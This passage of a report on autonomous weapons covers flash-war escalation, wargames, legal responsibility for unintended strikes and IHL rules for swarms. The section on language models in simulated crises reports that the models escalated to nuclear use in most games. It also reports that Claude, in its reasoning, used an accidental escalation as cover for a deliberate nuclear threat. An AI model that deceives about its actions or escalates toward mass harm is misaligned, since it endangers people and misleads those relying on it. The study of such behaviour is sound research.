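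The multiple can exceed 1 even if neither side intends to escalate. Suppose both forces program their weapons to fire exactly as many munitions as the enemy did. If each swarm counts some incoming munitions twice, because it mistakes a relayed detection for a new one, it may count 10 munitions as 12 and fire 12 back, which is a multiple of 1.2.

If the two sides use different multiples, the exchange grows when the product of the two is greater than 1. Multiples of 1.5 and 0.6 give 0.9, so the exchange fades, while 1.5 and 0.8 give 1.2, so it grows even though one side always answers with less than it received.

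Something similar happened on Amazon in April 2011, in a case that Altmann and Sauer cite. Two booksellers used software to price an out-of-print biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out from the daily changes that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, while the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but nobody had tested them together.

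The faster each side responds, the further an exchange can go before someone stops it. Suppose each side has 200 munitions and fires back 1.2 for every one fired at it, and the first salvo is again ten. If each response takes two seconds, the two sides will have fired all 400 munitions after 24 seconds. If a person has to approve each response and takes five minutes each time, the same exchange lasts an hour and gives people 12 chances to end it.

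Real forces do not respond in fixed multiples. Destroyed launchers cannot fire back, weapons have limited range, and a commander may program a swarm to ignore small attacks. The model cannot give the probability of a flash war, but it shows that designers should measure how strongly and quickly a weapon responds and whether its response could provoke another.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. In a report that September, two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to an investor's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the later value of a share index. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading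 volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they had started with. As in the response model, each program responded to the other's output.

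This explanation is disputed. CNAS's report notes that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and that independent researchers found several causes. If manipulation played a part, the comparison with weapons is more worrying, because someone who understands how two swarms respond could provoke them on purpose. A third country, for example, might send false signals to set them against each other.

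Accounts also differ on what ended the crash. Altmann and Sauer credit "circuit breakers", rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, while CNAS says regulators introduced them afterwards. Both are partly right, because the Chicago exchange that traded the futures already had an automatic circuit breaker, and regulators later introduced breakers for individual shares. The Chicago breaker paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices began to recover. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

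The five-second pause interrupted the loop, even though it was too short for anyone to investigate what had gone wrong. An automatic pause might therefore help with weapons too. However, the exchange had the authority to stop every trader at once, whereas in war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and nobody can cancel a missile strike the next day.

In other respects, the comparison with the crash exaggerates the danger. An electronic order arrives almost instantly, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour needs 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres. An exchange can escalate faster than people can react only if the weapons are very fast or already close to each other. The crash is good evidence that programs can produce a spiral their owners did not want, but we can infer little from it about how often weapons would do so.

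### RAND's wargame

Unlike a stock market, a wargame can include alliances, threats and deaths. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Human players represented countries including the United States, Japan and China, whose forces all had many autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

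The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve. A country that lets its weapons fire without approval makes its threat more believable because its leaders have less opportunity to back down, which also makes mistakes harder to stop. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

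RAND called the study exploratory, and a single game cannot establish how often a crisis would escalate. The game used no real weapon software, so people had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, and the escalation partly reflects what they expected fast machines to do. The finding about autonomy settings is better supported because the players actually chose those settings.

### Language models in simulated crises

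Researchers can repeat a crisis game far more often if language models replace the human players. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment in which each of five models controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Companies have since replaced all five with much more capable models.

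In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

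Payne also built accidents into the simulation, and these are the part of the study most relevant to a flash war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that leader. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. The opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and the side that had the accident did not always want to clear up the confusion. In some games, Claude in its written reasoning treated its own accident as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

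Small changes in the situation had large effects. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Later work gives further reason to doubt that a model has one stable level of aggression. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again. It also cites a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The benchmark therefore repeats its runs and frames identical scenarios in different ways. In the response model, such an adviser might have a multiple of 0.8 with one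 wording and 1.2 with another.

These games are weak evidence about weapons in the field. A model playing a national leader writes paragraphs about reputation and territory, while a typical autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile and follows preset rules. The games did not test speed, since no turn ended until both players had finished. Some of the aggression came from the instructions, which described one leader as tolerant of risk and in some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

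The results would matter more if a commander with seconds to decide simply accepted a model's advice, or if a language model planned a swarm's mission, as in the reconnaissance simulation by Kekatos and colleagues. A model's advice can differ from what people would do on their own. Payne summarises a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

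### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics object that a clash between weapons is not yet a war. One swarm may destroy another in 24 seconds, but political leaders still decide whether to send more forces, attack cities or negotiate. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that armed forces want weapons that work and remain under control. Many predictions of escalation assume that governments will act against these interests. Faster software could even give leaders more time by detecting a missile launch sooner.

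Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes mainly about nuclear forces, where governments have the strongest reasons to keep control. The incentives are different for a cheap drone such as Russia's V2U, which its makers built with no means of recall. Competition may also change what a force is willing to risk. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made faster but worse decisions.

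*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report by the American research organisation CNA, also argues that the common fears are exaggerated, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that includes planning and supervision. This is a fair answer to the fear of a weapon acting entirely by itself, but it is less reassuring after the accidents with Patriot and the Gettysburg, where that larger process also failed.

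Leaders may also tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security professionals in wargames retaliated less strongly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

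Opponents reply that countries also start fighting more easily when fewer lives are at risk. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons make small conflicts between major powers more likely, and that these could grow into larger wars. The Forge, an Australian military website, describes a continuing debate over which effect is stronger. Both effects could occur together, if countries began more exchanges but responded less strongly in each. But the restraint in 2019 came from a president who considered how many people would die. Software that answers every attack automatically would limit its response in the same way only if someone had programmed it to.

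No flash war has been documented. Even in Ukraine, where both sides have used autonomous drones, there is no public evidence that opposing drones have escalated a fight by reacting to each other. This is only modestly reassuring, because large autonomous swarms have had little chance to meet. Horowitz concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the argument. Scharre himself expects it to be several decades before machines fight along an entire front at speeds beyond human control.

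A brief, unintended battle seems more plausible than a whole war that begins and ends without human decisions, but such a battle could still cause a war. If a clash between two swarms sank a warship in 30 seconds, leaders would learn of the deaths before investigators could establish which side had fired first. Each government would also have recordings that appeared to show the other attacking.

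### Hotlines, signals and firing limits

A hotline cannot stop an exchange that lasts 24 seconds, but it can help leaders prevent another. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Scharre doubts that a call would have settled the false alarm of 1983, because the Soviet leadership had no reason to believe an American denial. A government that wants others to believe its swarm fired by accident should therefore support the claim with visible action, such as withdrawing its other swarms.

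Horowitz suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies reduced dangerous encounters at sea. Countries would share information about autonomous systems they had deployed and notify each other of accidents. He writes that it would work best in peacetime. Outsiders also cannot see how much autonomy a weapon has, since that may depend on a single software setting.

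Countries could also agree on signals that weapons themselves recognise, such as a radio message that means "we are withdrawing". Without such a signal, a swarm that turns away to end a fight may look as if it is moving into position for another attack. But an enemy could send the message falsely to gain a few seconds. It would be safer for the signal to make the other swarm pause and alert its operator, while still letting it shoot down incoming missiles.

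Firing limits depend less on trust. In the earlier example, if each side's weapons could fire only 30 munitions before a person had to approve more, the exchange would stop after about ten seconds, with 60 munitions fired instead of 400. A limit can work even if only one side adopts it, because once that side's swarm stops firing, opposing weapons that only respond to attacks will stop too. But a swarm that stops after firing 30 munitions may lose to a deliberate attack, so commanders will want a high limit or none.

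One way to reduce this conflict is to let weapons defend themselves freely but require a person's approval before they attack whatever fired at them. A ship that shoots down an incoming missile protects itself without giving the enemy new losses to avenge, whereas an automatic strike on the launcher may provoke another salvo. The distinction is imperfect because a defensive missile can hit the wrong aircraft, as Patriot missiles have done.

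Altmann and Sauer consider a broader agreement, under which major powers would restrict encounters between swarms and forbid autonomous attacks on certain targets, such as nuclear weapons. They think states with autonomous weapons would probably refuse to give up so much military capability. The rule on nuclear targets seems easier to accept, because neither side gains from making the other fear losing its ability to retaliate. Even a small swarm near a missile base or a warning radar could cause that fear.

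Countries can check the distance between their weapons more easily than they can check each other's software. If two countries kept their swarms 20 kilometres apart, slow drones would take several minutes to cross the gap, and satellites or radar could detect a violation. A missile at the speed of sound would cross it in about a minute, so faster weapons would have to be kept farther apart. There may not be enough room for this in a narrow strait or along a disputed border, so a limit on automatic counter-attacks matters most in those places.

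## Who is responsible for harm that no one ordered?

Two swarms could clash and kill people when neither government wanted it, or a late or false message could send a single weapon to the wrong place. International law has three main ways of holding someone responsible for such harm, and each requires proof of different things.

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | What a court must find | Main consequence |
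|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A state | Someone whose conduct counts as the state's broke an international rule | The state must make good the harm |
| Direct criminal liability | A person who committed a crime or helped with it | A war crime and the required intent | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A commander | Forces under the commander's control committed a crime, and the commander failed to prevent or punish it | Prison |

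According to *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, state and individual responsibility apply at the same time, so a state and its soldiers can both be responsible for the same attack.

### Twelve munitions and an ambulance

Suppose a commander sends twelve loitering munitions to destroy several rocket launchers on a country road. An operator launches them, and an ally's surveillance drone supplies the target tracks. The munitions divide the launchers among themselves by auction. Each munition has a sensor that can find a vehicle but cannot tell a launcher from an ambulance.

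1. A launcher drives behind a barn, and an ambulance comes out on the other side. The ally's software attaches the launcher's track to the ambulance.
2. Four seconds later, the software detects its mistake and sends a message that cancels the track.
3. Eleven munitions receive the message within a second. A congested relay delays the copy for the twelfth, which has claimed that target.
4. Fifteen seconds after the ally sent the cancellation, the twelfth munition hits the ambulance and kills three people. The message would have arrived ten seconds later.

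Nobody ordered an attack on an ambulance, and nobody wanted one.

### The state

The commander, the operator and the military network staff all belong to the armed forces, so their conduct counts as the state's. A court could hold the state responsible without working out which of them made the decisive mistake, but it would have to find that the state broke a rule. A mistaken attack does not always break one. International humanitarian law (IHL) requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. The case for a breach is strong if the force knew its relay was congested and launched anyway. If the relay had never failed before, the state could argue that it had taken every feasible precaution.

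Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. That seems right about whose conduct counts as the state's, but what counts as a breach is less clear. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) consider it unsettled when an unintended incident violates international humanitarian law (IHL) and how well a user must be able to foresee a weapon's effects.

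A judgment on Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 suggests how far state responsibility can reach. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for destroying the airliner over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. The judges thought that whoever fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They did not need to decide exactly who that was, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both its own forces and the separatists. Russia said it would ignore the judgment, which will be hard to enforce.

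Attribution is harder if an armed group launches the munitions with a state's help. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) describes two competing tests. The International Court of Justice requires effective control, meaning that the state directed or enforced the violations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control of the group as sufficient. A state that gave a militia swarm software and a feed of tracking data, but chose none of the attacks, might escape responsibility under the first test but not the second.

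### What counts as intent

Criminal courts need proof about a particular person's state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires "intent and knowledge" for a crime. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it, or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts excludes liability if the person therefore lacked the required intent. The commander and the operator believed the track was a launcher, so on these facts neither intended to attack an ambulance.

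Most scholars read "will occur" in the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, uses "wilfully" instead. The ICRC reads this as including recklessness, and international tribunals have agreed. As Bo and colleagues note, the same attack might therefore be a war crime under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. Neither treaty makes carelessness alone a war crime, although some national laws do.

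The word "will" is hard to apply when one person approves many attacks, because harm that is unlikely in any one attack can become nearly certain overall. Suppose each munition has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. A commander who launches twelve accepts a risk of about 1.2% that at least one will do so. A general who approves 1,000 such missions can expect about 12 wrong attacks and is practically certain of at least one. The general therefore knows with more certainty than anyone else involved that civilians will come under attack, but is probably not a war criminal as a result, because courts try particular attacks and the general could not have known which ones would go wrong.

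Attacks in which people control the weapons can also end without a conviction. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building after equipment faults cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages. The charity telephoned an American officer during the attack, but staff at his headquarters understood the mistake only after the aircraft had stopped firing. The US military disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings, said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. People aimed and fired every shot at Kunduz, so if nobody went to prison over the ambulance, autonomy would not necessarily be the reason.

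### Why command responsibility fits machines badly

Command responsibility looks more promising for accidents, because it also covers commanders who should have known what was happening. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally responsible under these conditions:

- Forces under the commander committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- The commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over them.
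- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities.

The crime must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* list a crime by the commander's forces as a separate element, and the ambulance case fails on that element. A war crime requires intent, which a munition lacks, so unless a person under the commander committed one, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. If an operator had deliberately fed the munitions the tracks of ambulances, the operator would have committed a war crime, and a commander who ignored signs of it could be liable under Article 28.

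The other conditions also assume human subordinates. Officers control soldiers through orders, training and discipline, but their control over a munition depends on its software and its link. Bo and colleagues cite a proposal that commanders have effective control of a weapon if they monitor it in real time and can change its instructions or abort its mission. By that test, the commander had lost control of the twelfth munition but still controlled the other eleven. A broken link would thus weaken the case against the commander, so commanders would have less reason to maintain their links. Courts could avoid this by judging control at launch, when the commander could still have waited for the relay to recover.

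Article 28 is hard to satisfy even when the subordinates are human. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic. The majority held, among other things, that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what a remote commander could do about troops abroad. A commander could similarly argue that a congested relay limited their control over munitions beyond a ridge.

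Some scholars would treat the weapon as a subordinate, so that the "should have known" standard applies to its errors. A commander who knew that a software update would make the weapon more accurate but did not install it, for example, could then be held responsible. But courts would have to pretend that a machine can have intent and commit a crime. If states want to punish commanders who launch weapons carelessly, it would be simpler to make that a new offence.

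### The commander and the operator

If no subordinate committed a crime, the case against the commander depends on what the commander knew before launch. If the network staff had reported delays of 25 seconds, and the commander sent the munitions onto a road with civilian traffic anyway, a court might find recklessness under Additional Protocol I. If nobody had reported the delays, the commander was at most careless in not asking. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* stresses that a commander can breach IHL duties without committing a war crime. A commander who never tried to check the link could lose the command without facing trial in The Hague.

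The operator had at most 15 seconds. If the abort signal used the same relay as the cancellation, it would also have arrived too late, and punishing the operator would be unjust. If the operator instead recognised the ambulance on video, had a working abort button and chose not to press it, a rule that let them go free would be hard to defend, but the law is still unclear. Bo and colleagues report that scholars disagree on whether failing to stop an unlawful attack counts as committing it, and that the states drafting the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

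An operator who approved the attack might still have contributed little to it, especially if operators in that unit only confirmed what the software proposed. The ResQu model of Douer and Meyer puts a number on that contribution:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty (entropy) about whether the weapon attacks, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the automation's data and advice, Y, are known. Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator goes against the software one time in ten, whichever label it gives. Then H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. At one time in a hundred, the share drops to 8%.

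Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simulated autonomous weapon with a rational operator who could overrule it. The operator's share of responsibility fell below 20% when the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. These figures assume that the operator and the software's designers weigh mistakes alike. When the operator and designers weighed mistakes very differently, the operator's share rose to between 40% and 50%, even with software three times as good.

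An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, so a high share does not show good judgement. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular death. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures. One compares how much the person's own observations and the system's information each contributed to the person's beliefs. The other rates how reasonable the person's choice was, given those beliefs. An operator who approved the ambulance's track with only the network's information would have contributed nothing to the belief that it was a launcher, and would have made a reasonable choice given that belief. An investigator should then look at whoever supplied the information.

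### The network staff, the developer and the ally

The network staff were closest to the fault. Article 25 of the Rome Statute holds a person liable for assisting a crime only if they did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a technician who lets a relay become congested has no such purpose. A military court could still punish the staff for neglecting their duty if they knew about the delay and did not report it, as the crew of the USS Gettysburg did not report faults in the ship's identification system. If a private company ran the relay, its conduct would count as the state's only in certain cases, such as when it acted on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control.

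Suppose the developer had programmed the munitions to trust a track for 30 seconds without an update. With a five-second limit, the twelfth munition would have abandoned the attack about ten seconds before impact. The 30-second limit may still have been sensible, because with a shorter one the munitions would abandon attacks on many real launchers whenever the radio failed briefly. If the developer told the army about the limit, the army chose to accept the risk. The developer is much more to blame if it hid test results in which late messages caused wrong attacks, but a war crimes court would still need proof that it acted for the purpose of facilitating a crime.

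Bo and colleagues identify two more obstacles to prosecuting developers. Several teams may have written parts of the software for different purposes, so it can be hard to find who made the relevant choice. A war crime must also have a sufficient connection with an armed conflict, which is hard to prove if the developer finished the work years before the war. Updates written during the war would make that connection easier to show. The state has its own duty to review new weapons. If it bought the munitions without a proper review, it is responsible for that failure even if nobody can blame the developer.

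The ally supplied the false track, but it noticed the mistake within seconds and tried to correct it. Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. Lawyers dispute whether the helper must also intend to assist the violation. Either way, the ally is probably not responsible for this attack, since it did not know that the twelfth munition had not received the message.

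The ally's position would change if such attacks continued. If it still sent tracks over the same relay after a third ambulance was attacked, it would know that its help was leading to these attacks. Many lawyers also read the Geneva Conventions as obliging states to use their influence to make others respect IHL. The ally should at least suspend the feed until its partner has repaired the link.

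### Is there a responsibility gap?

None of these people seems likely to go to prison for the three deaths. The philosopher Robert Sparrow predicted this kind of outcome in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths it causes, because that is the least we owe to the people we kill. He thinks a sufficiently autonomous weapon makes this impossible. It would be unfair to blame its programmers for choices they could not predict, especially if they warned the buyer, or its commander for choices the weapon made. The machine cannot be held responsible either, since nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow objects to armies declaring the commander responsible anyway, because this would punish people for things they did not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

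Sparrow had in mind intelligent machines that learn and form their own plans. The munitions in the ambulance case are much simpler, and were unpredictable because of the links between them. His argument may apply even better to this case, because the harm arose from five small contributions, none of which was terrible by itself.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war and former American military lawyer, took the opposite view in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons. People decide how to program a weapon and when to use it, so they can be responsible for an attack that none of them controls at the time. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes this view, operators who deploy the system remain responsible for any fallout. On this view, the relevant choice is the decision to launch. If a commander sends munitions onto a public road when they can't recognise an ambulance and their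 communication link may be slow, it is no excuse that nobody could predict which vehicle they would hit, because that unpredictability was itself a reason not to launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about negligence in civil law. If a type of harm is foreseeable, the person who deployed an AI system cannot escape liability on the grounds that the system's exact behaviour was unforeseeable.

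Schmitt's argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible in any sense, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody is criminally liable, because a person can be to blame for a launch without having the intent that Article 30 requires. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably and unobserved.

Bo and colleagues take a position between the two. They find that existing law covers a person who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians or is practically certain that it will. It also lets victims' states hold the attacking state responsible for failures spread across many people. The law is less certain about recklessness, failures to intervene and accidents that someone should have foreseen. These disputes predate autonomous weapons, which make them more pressing.

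This is the most convincing of the three accounts, but links between machines add a further difficulty because they divide knowledge as well as tasks. In the ambulance case, the network staff knew about the delay, the developer knew about the 30-second limit, and the operator knew that civilians used the road. Anyone who knew all three facts and launched anyway would have been reckless, but each of them knew only one, so possibly nobody was. Remedies should therefore bring this knowledge together before an attack, in addition to finding someone to blame afterwards.

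### Deciding in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" for periods in which they cannot intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. Lawyers, engineers and operational experts would help the commander work through simulated missions, slowing down fast ones until a person could follow each decision. The directive would set out the permitted missions, the conditions in which the system works, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records the system must keep. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised.

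A directive might forbid the twelve munitions from attacking any track older than five seconds on roads that civilians use. To write that rule, the commander would have to ask how long messages take and how long the software treats a track as reliable, which would bring together facts that were previously scattered. A signed directive would also make recklessness easier to prove, since it would record which risks the commander knew about.

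Devitt admits that the medical model often fails. Studies have found little connection between patients' directives and the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. War is at least as unpredictable, and an enemy will try to create situations that the directive does not cover. Commanders may also sign long documents they have not understood. Devitt argues that commanders who receive incomplete information cannot be morally responsible for what they approve, so the value of a directive depends on how well they were briefed.

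### Records and names

Investigators of the ambulance attack would need to know when the ally sent the cancellation and where it stopped. The twelfth munition's log would not show this, even if it survived the explosion, because the munition never received the message. The ally's drone, the relay and the other munitions would all have to keep logs with synchronized clocks. If two clocks differed by 20 seconds, investigators could not tell whether the ally sent the cancellation before or after the impact. An ally might also refuse to share its log, so partners should agree on access before they connect their systems.

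Bo and colleagues think such records could help trace an act to a person. But a log that shows a 25-second delay in the relay does not show whether anyone should have prevented it, which depends on whether that was someone's job. Armed forces could name an officer for each type of link to set the longest acceptable delay, measure the actual delay before and during the mission, and report it to the commander. Naming an officer for every link would be impractical, since twelve munitions alone form 66 pairs.

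*Accountability for the taking of human life with LAWS in war* defines accountability as "the obligation to explain one's action to a forum". A named officer would have to give that explanation even if no crime had occurred. This requirement is useful only if the officer can also stop the attack. Douer and Meyer warn of a "double bind" in which people have a duty without the authority to fulfil it, and take the blame when the system fails. The officer in charge of the relay should therefore be able to suspend attacks when delays exceed the limit, without first persuading the commander.

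To automate part of this, Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system, tying it to an identified legal person and having software check its actions against legal limits as they happen. This could be practical for a company's AI agents, which are usually online. But a munition that had lost its link would have to rely on limits stored on board, and those, like its track, might be out of date because it could not receive updates.

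### Who should pay?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies that build autonomous weapons to be liable for the harm they cause. Makers know their software best, and the risk of paying damages would give them a reason to test how it handles messages that arrive late. Courts have begun to consider such liability outside war. Blycha and colleagues cite California's suit of 16 November 2026, which alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

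Claims against makers are much harder to win when the harm happens in war. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies involved in building the Aegis system, but in 1992 an American appeals court rejected the claims because they arose from combat. In 1988, the US Supreme Court had ruled in a separate case that military contractors are generally not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. This is partly reasonable, because the army in the ambulance case might have asked for the 30-second limit itself. Makers should be liable mainly when they conceal a known danger or deliver something other than what the buyer approved.

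In 1996, without admitting legal liability, the United States agreed in a settlement with Iran to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Flight 655 victims. The payment came almost eight years after the shootdown and depended on the two governments reaching a deal. States could make such payments automatic. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a system of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations of IHL involving autonomous weapons, even if no individual had committed a crime.

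A 1972 treaty on space objects goes further, making the launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris over Canadian territory. Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, the ambulance crew's families would need to prove only whose munition it was. States would resist a rule that could cost them a great deal in a long war, and an enemy would rarely pay while the fighting continued. The rule would not punish anyone, so it could not replace criminal trials for people who attack civilians on purpose. But it would cover accidents like this one, where the harm is clear but the guilt is divided among people who each knew too little.

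## What do existing and proposed rules require?

Most duties in international humanitarian law (IHL) apply to the people who plan an attack or launch a weapon, before any question of compensation arises. States wrote these rules for commanders who choose their targets. In 2026 they argued over whether weapons that choose their own targets need further rules.

### Judging every strike in advance

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

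Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not yet know what it will strike or when, so they cannot apply these rules to one building at one moment, as a pilot can. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Before activating it, the user must make sure that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time during that operation, would be lawful, even if circumstances change in reasonably foreseeable ways.

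Suppose ten drones with one warhead each search a district where 50 vehicles match their target profile. The commander doesn't have to consider each of the more than ten billion possible sets of ten targets. If all 50 vehicles are enemy tanks, every set satisfies the rule of distinction. If one is an ambulance and the drones choose ten vehicles at random, there is a 20% chance that they will attack it. The commander mainly needs to know what the district contains, which is much easier for a small area and a short mission.

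Proportionality is harder to judge for a group, because the value of one strike can depend on the others. If a drone's message claiming a truck as its target gets lost, a second drone may hit the wreck. The second strike gains nothing, so any civilian harm expected from it would be excessive. Poor communication caused repeat strikes like this among Lott and Honary's simulated robots. A commander who knows how often it causes them must take them into account before launch. Not knowing the rate is no excuse, because attackers must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need.

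The law sometimes lets an attacker treat several strikes as one attack. In the ICRC's example, munitions that attack several radars may form part of one attack on an air-defence system, so each strike counts for more than the loss of a single radar. But the attack must have defined limits, so an army can't treat a month of unrelated strikes by the same swarm as one attack.

The duty to cancel an attack continues after launch, and the link to the operator matters most for this duty. The ICRC argues that a timer or self-deactivation device does not by itself satisfy the rule on precautions. If a weapon that people can call off could do the same job, the attacker may have to use it instead. The rule requires feasible precautions, meaning those practicable in the circumstances, so an army under heavy jamming can argue that no such weapon was available. That argument is weaker at short range,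 where an operator can control a drone through an optical fibre despite the jamming.

Not every state accepts so strict a standard. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. The treaty rules refer to expected harm and feasible precautions, which sounds more lenient than a requirement to make sure of every possible strike. Which standard applies may determine whether a commander can launch a weapon in a town at all, though it makes little difference on an empty sea.

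### Are complex swarms illegal?

The ICRC doubts that a commander can direct or limit the effects of a complex swarm as the law requires, because the swarm's emergent behaviour can be predicted only as a set of probabilities. It concludes that such swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature if they rely on machine learning. If so, an army could not lawfully use them even far from civilians.

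The ICRC's conclusion seems too broad. Every weapon's effects are a matter of probability; artillery shells, for example, scatter. Emergence also doesn't depend on learning, since the robots that Limsila and colleagues built followed a hand-written design. It matters more whether the worst outcome has a limit. A swarm that carries five electronic strike permits and cannot leave an empty stretch of sea may be unpredictable in detail, but its commander can still limit its effects. The ICRC's conclusion is stronger for a swarm whose possible targets nobody can list.

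The ICRC's warning about attacks on people is also stronger. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and no single gesture always means surrender. A large swarm that cannot recognise surrender or injury may keep striking until nobody is left alive. The ICRC thinks this could violate the ban on "denial of quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

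### When does a swarm need a new legal review?

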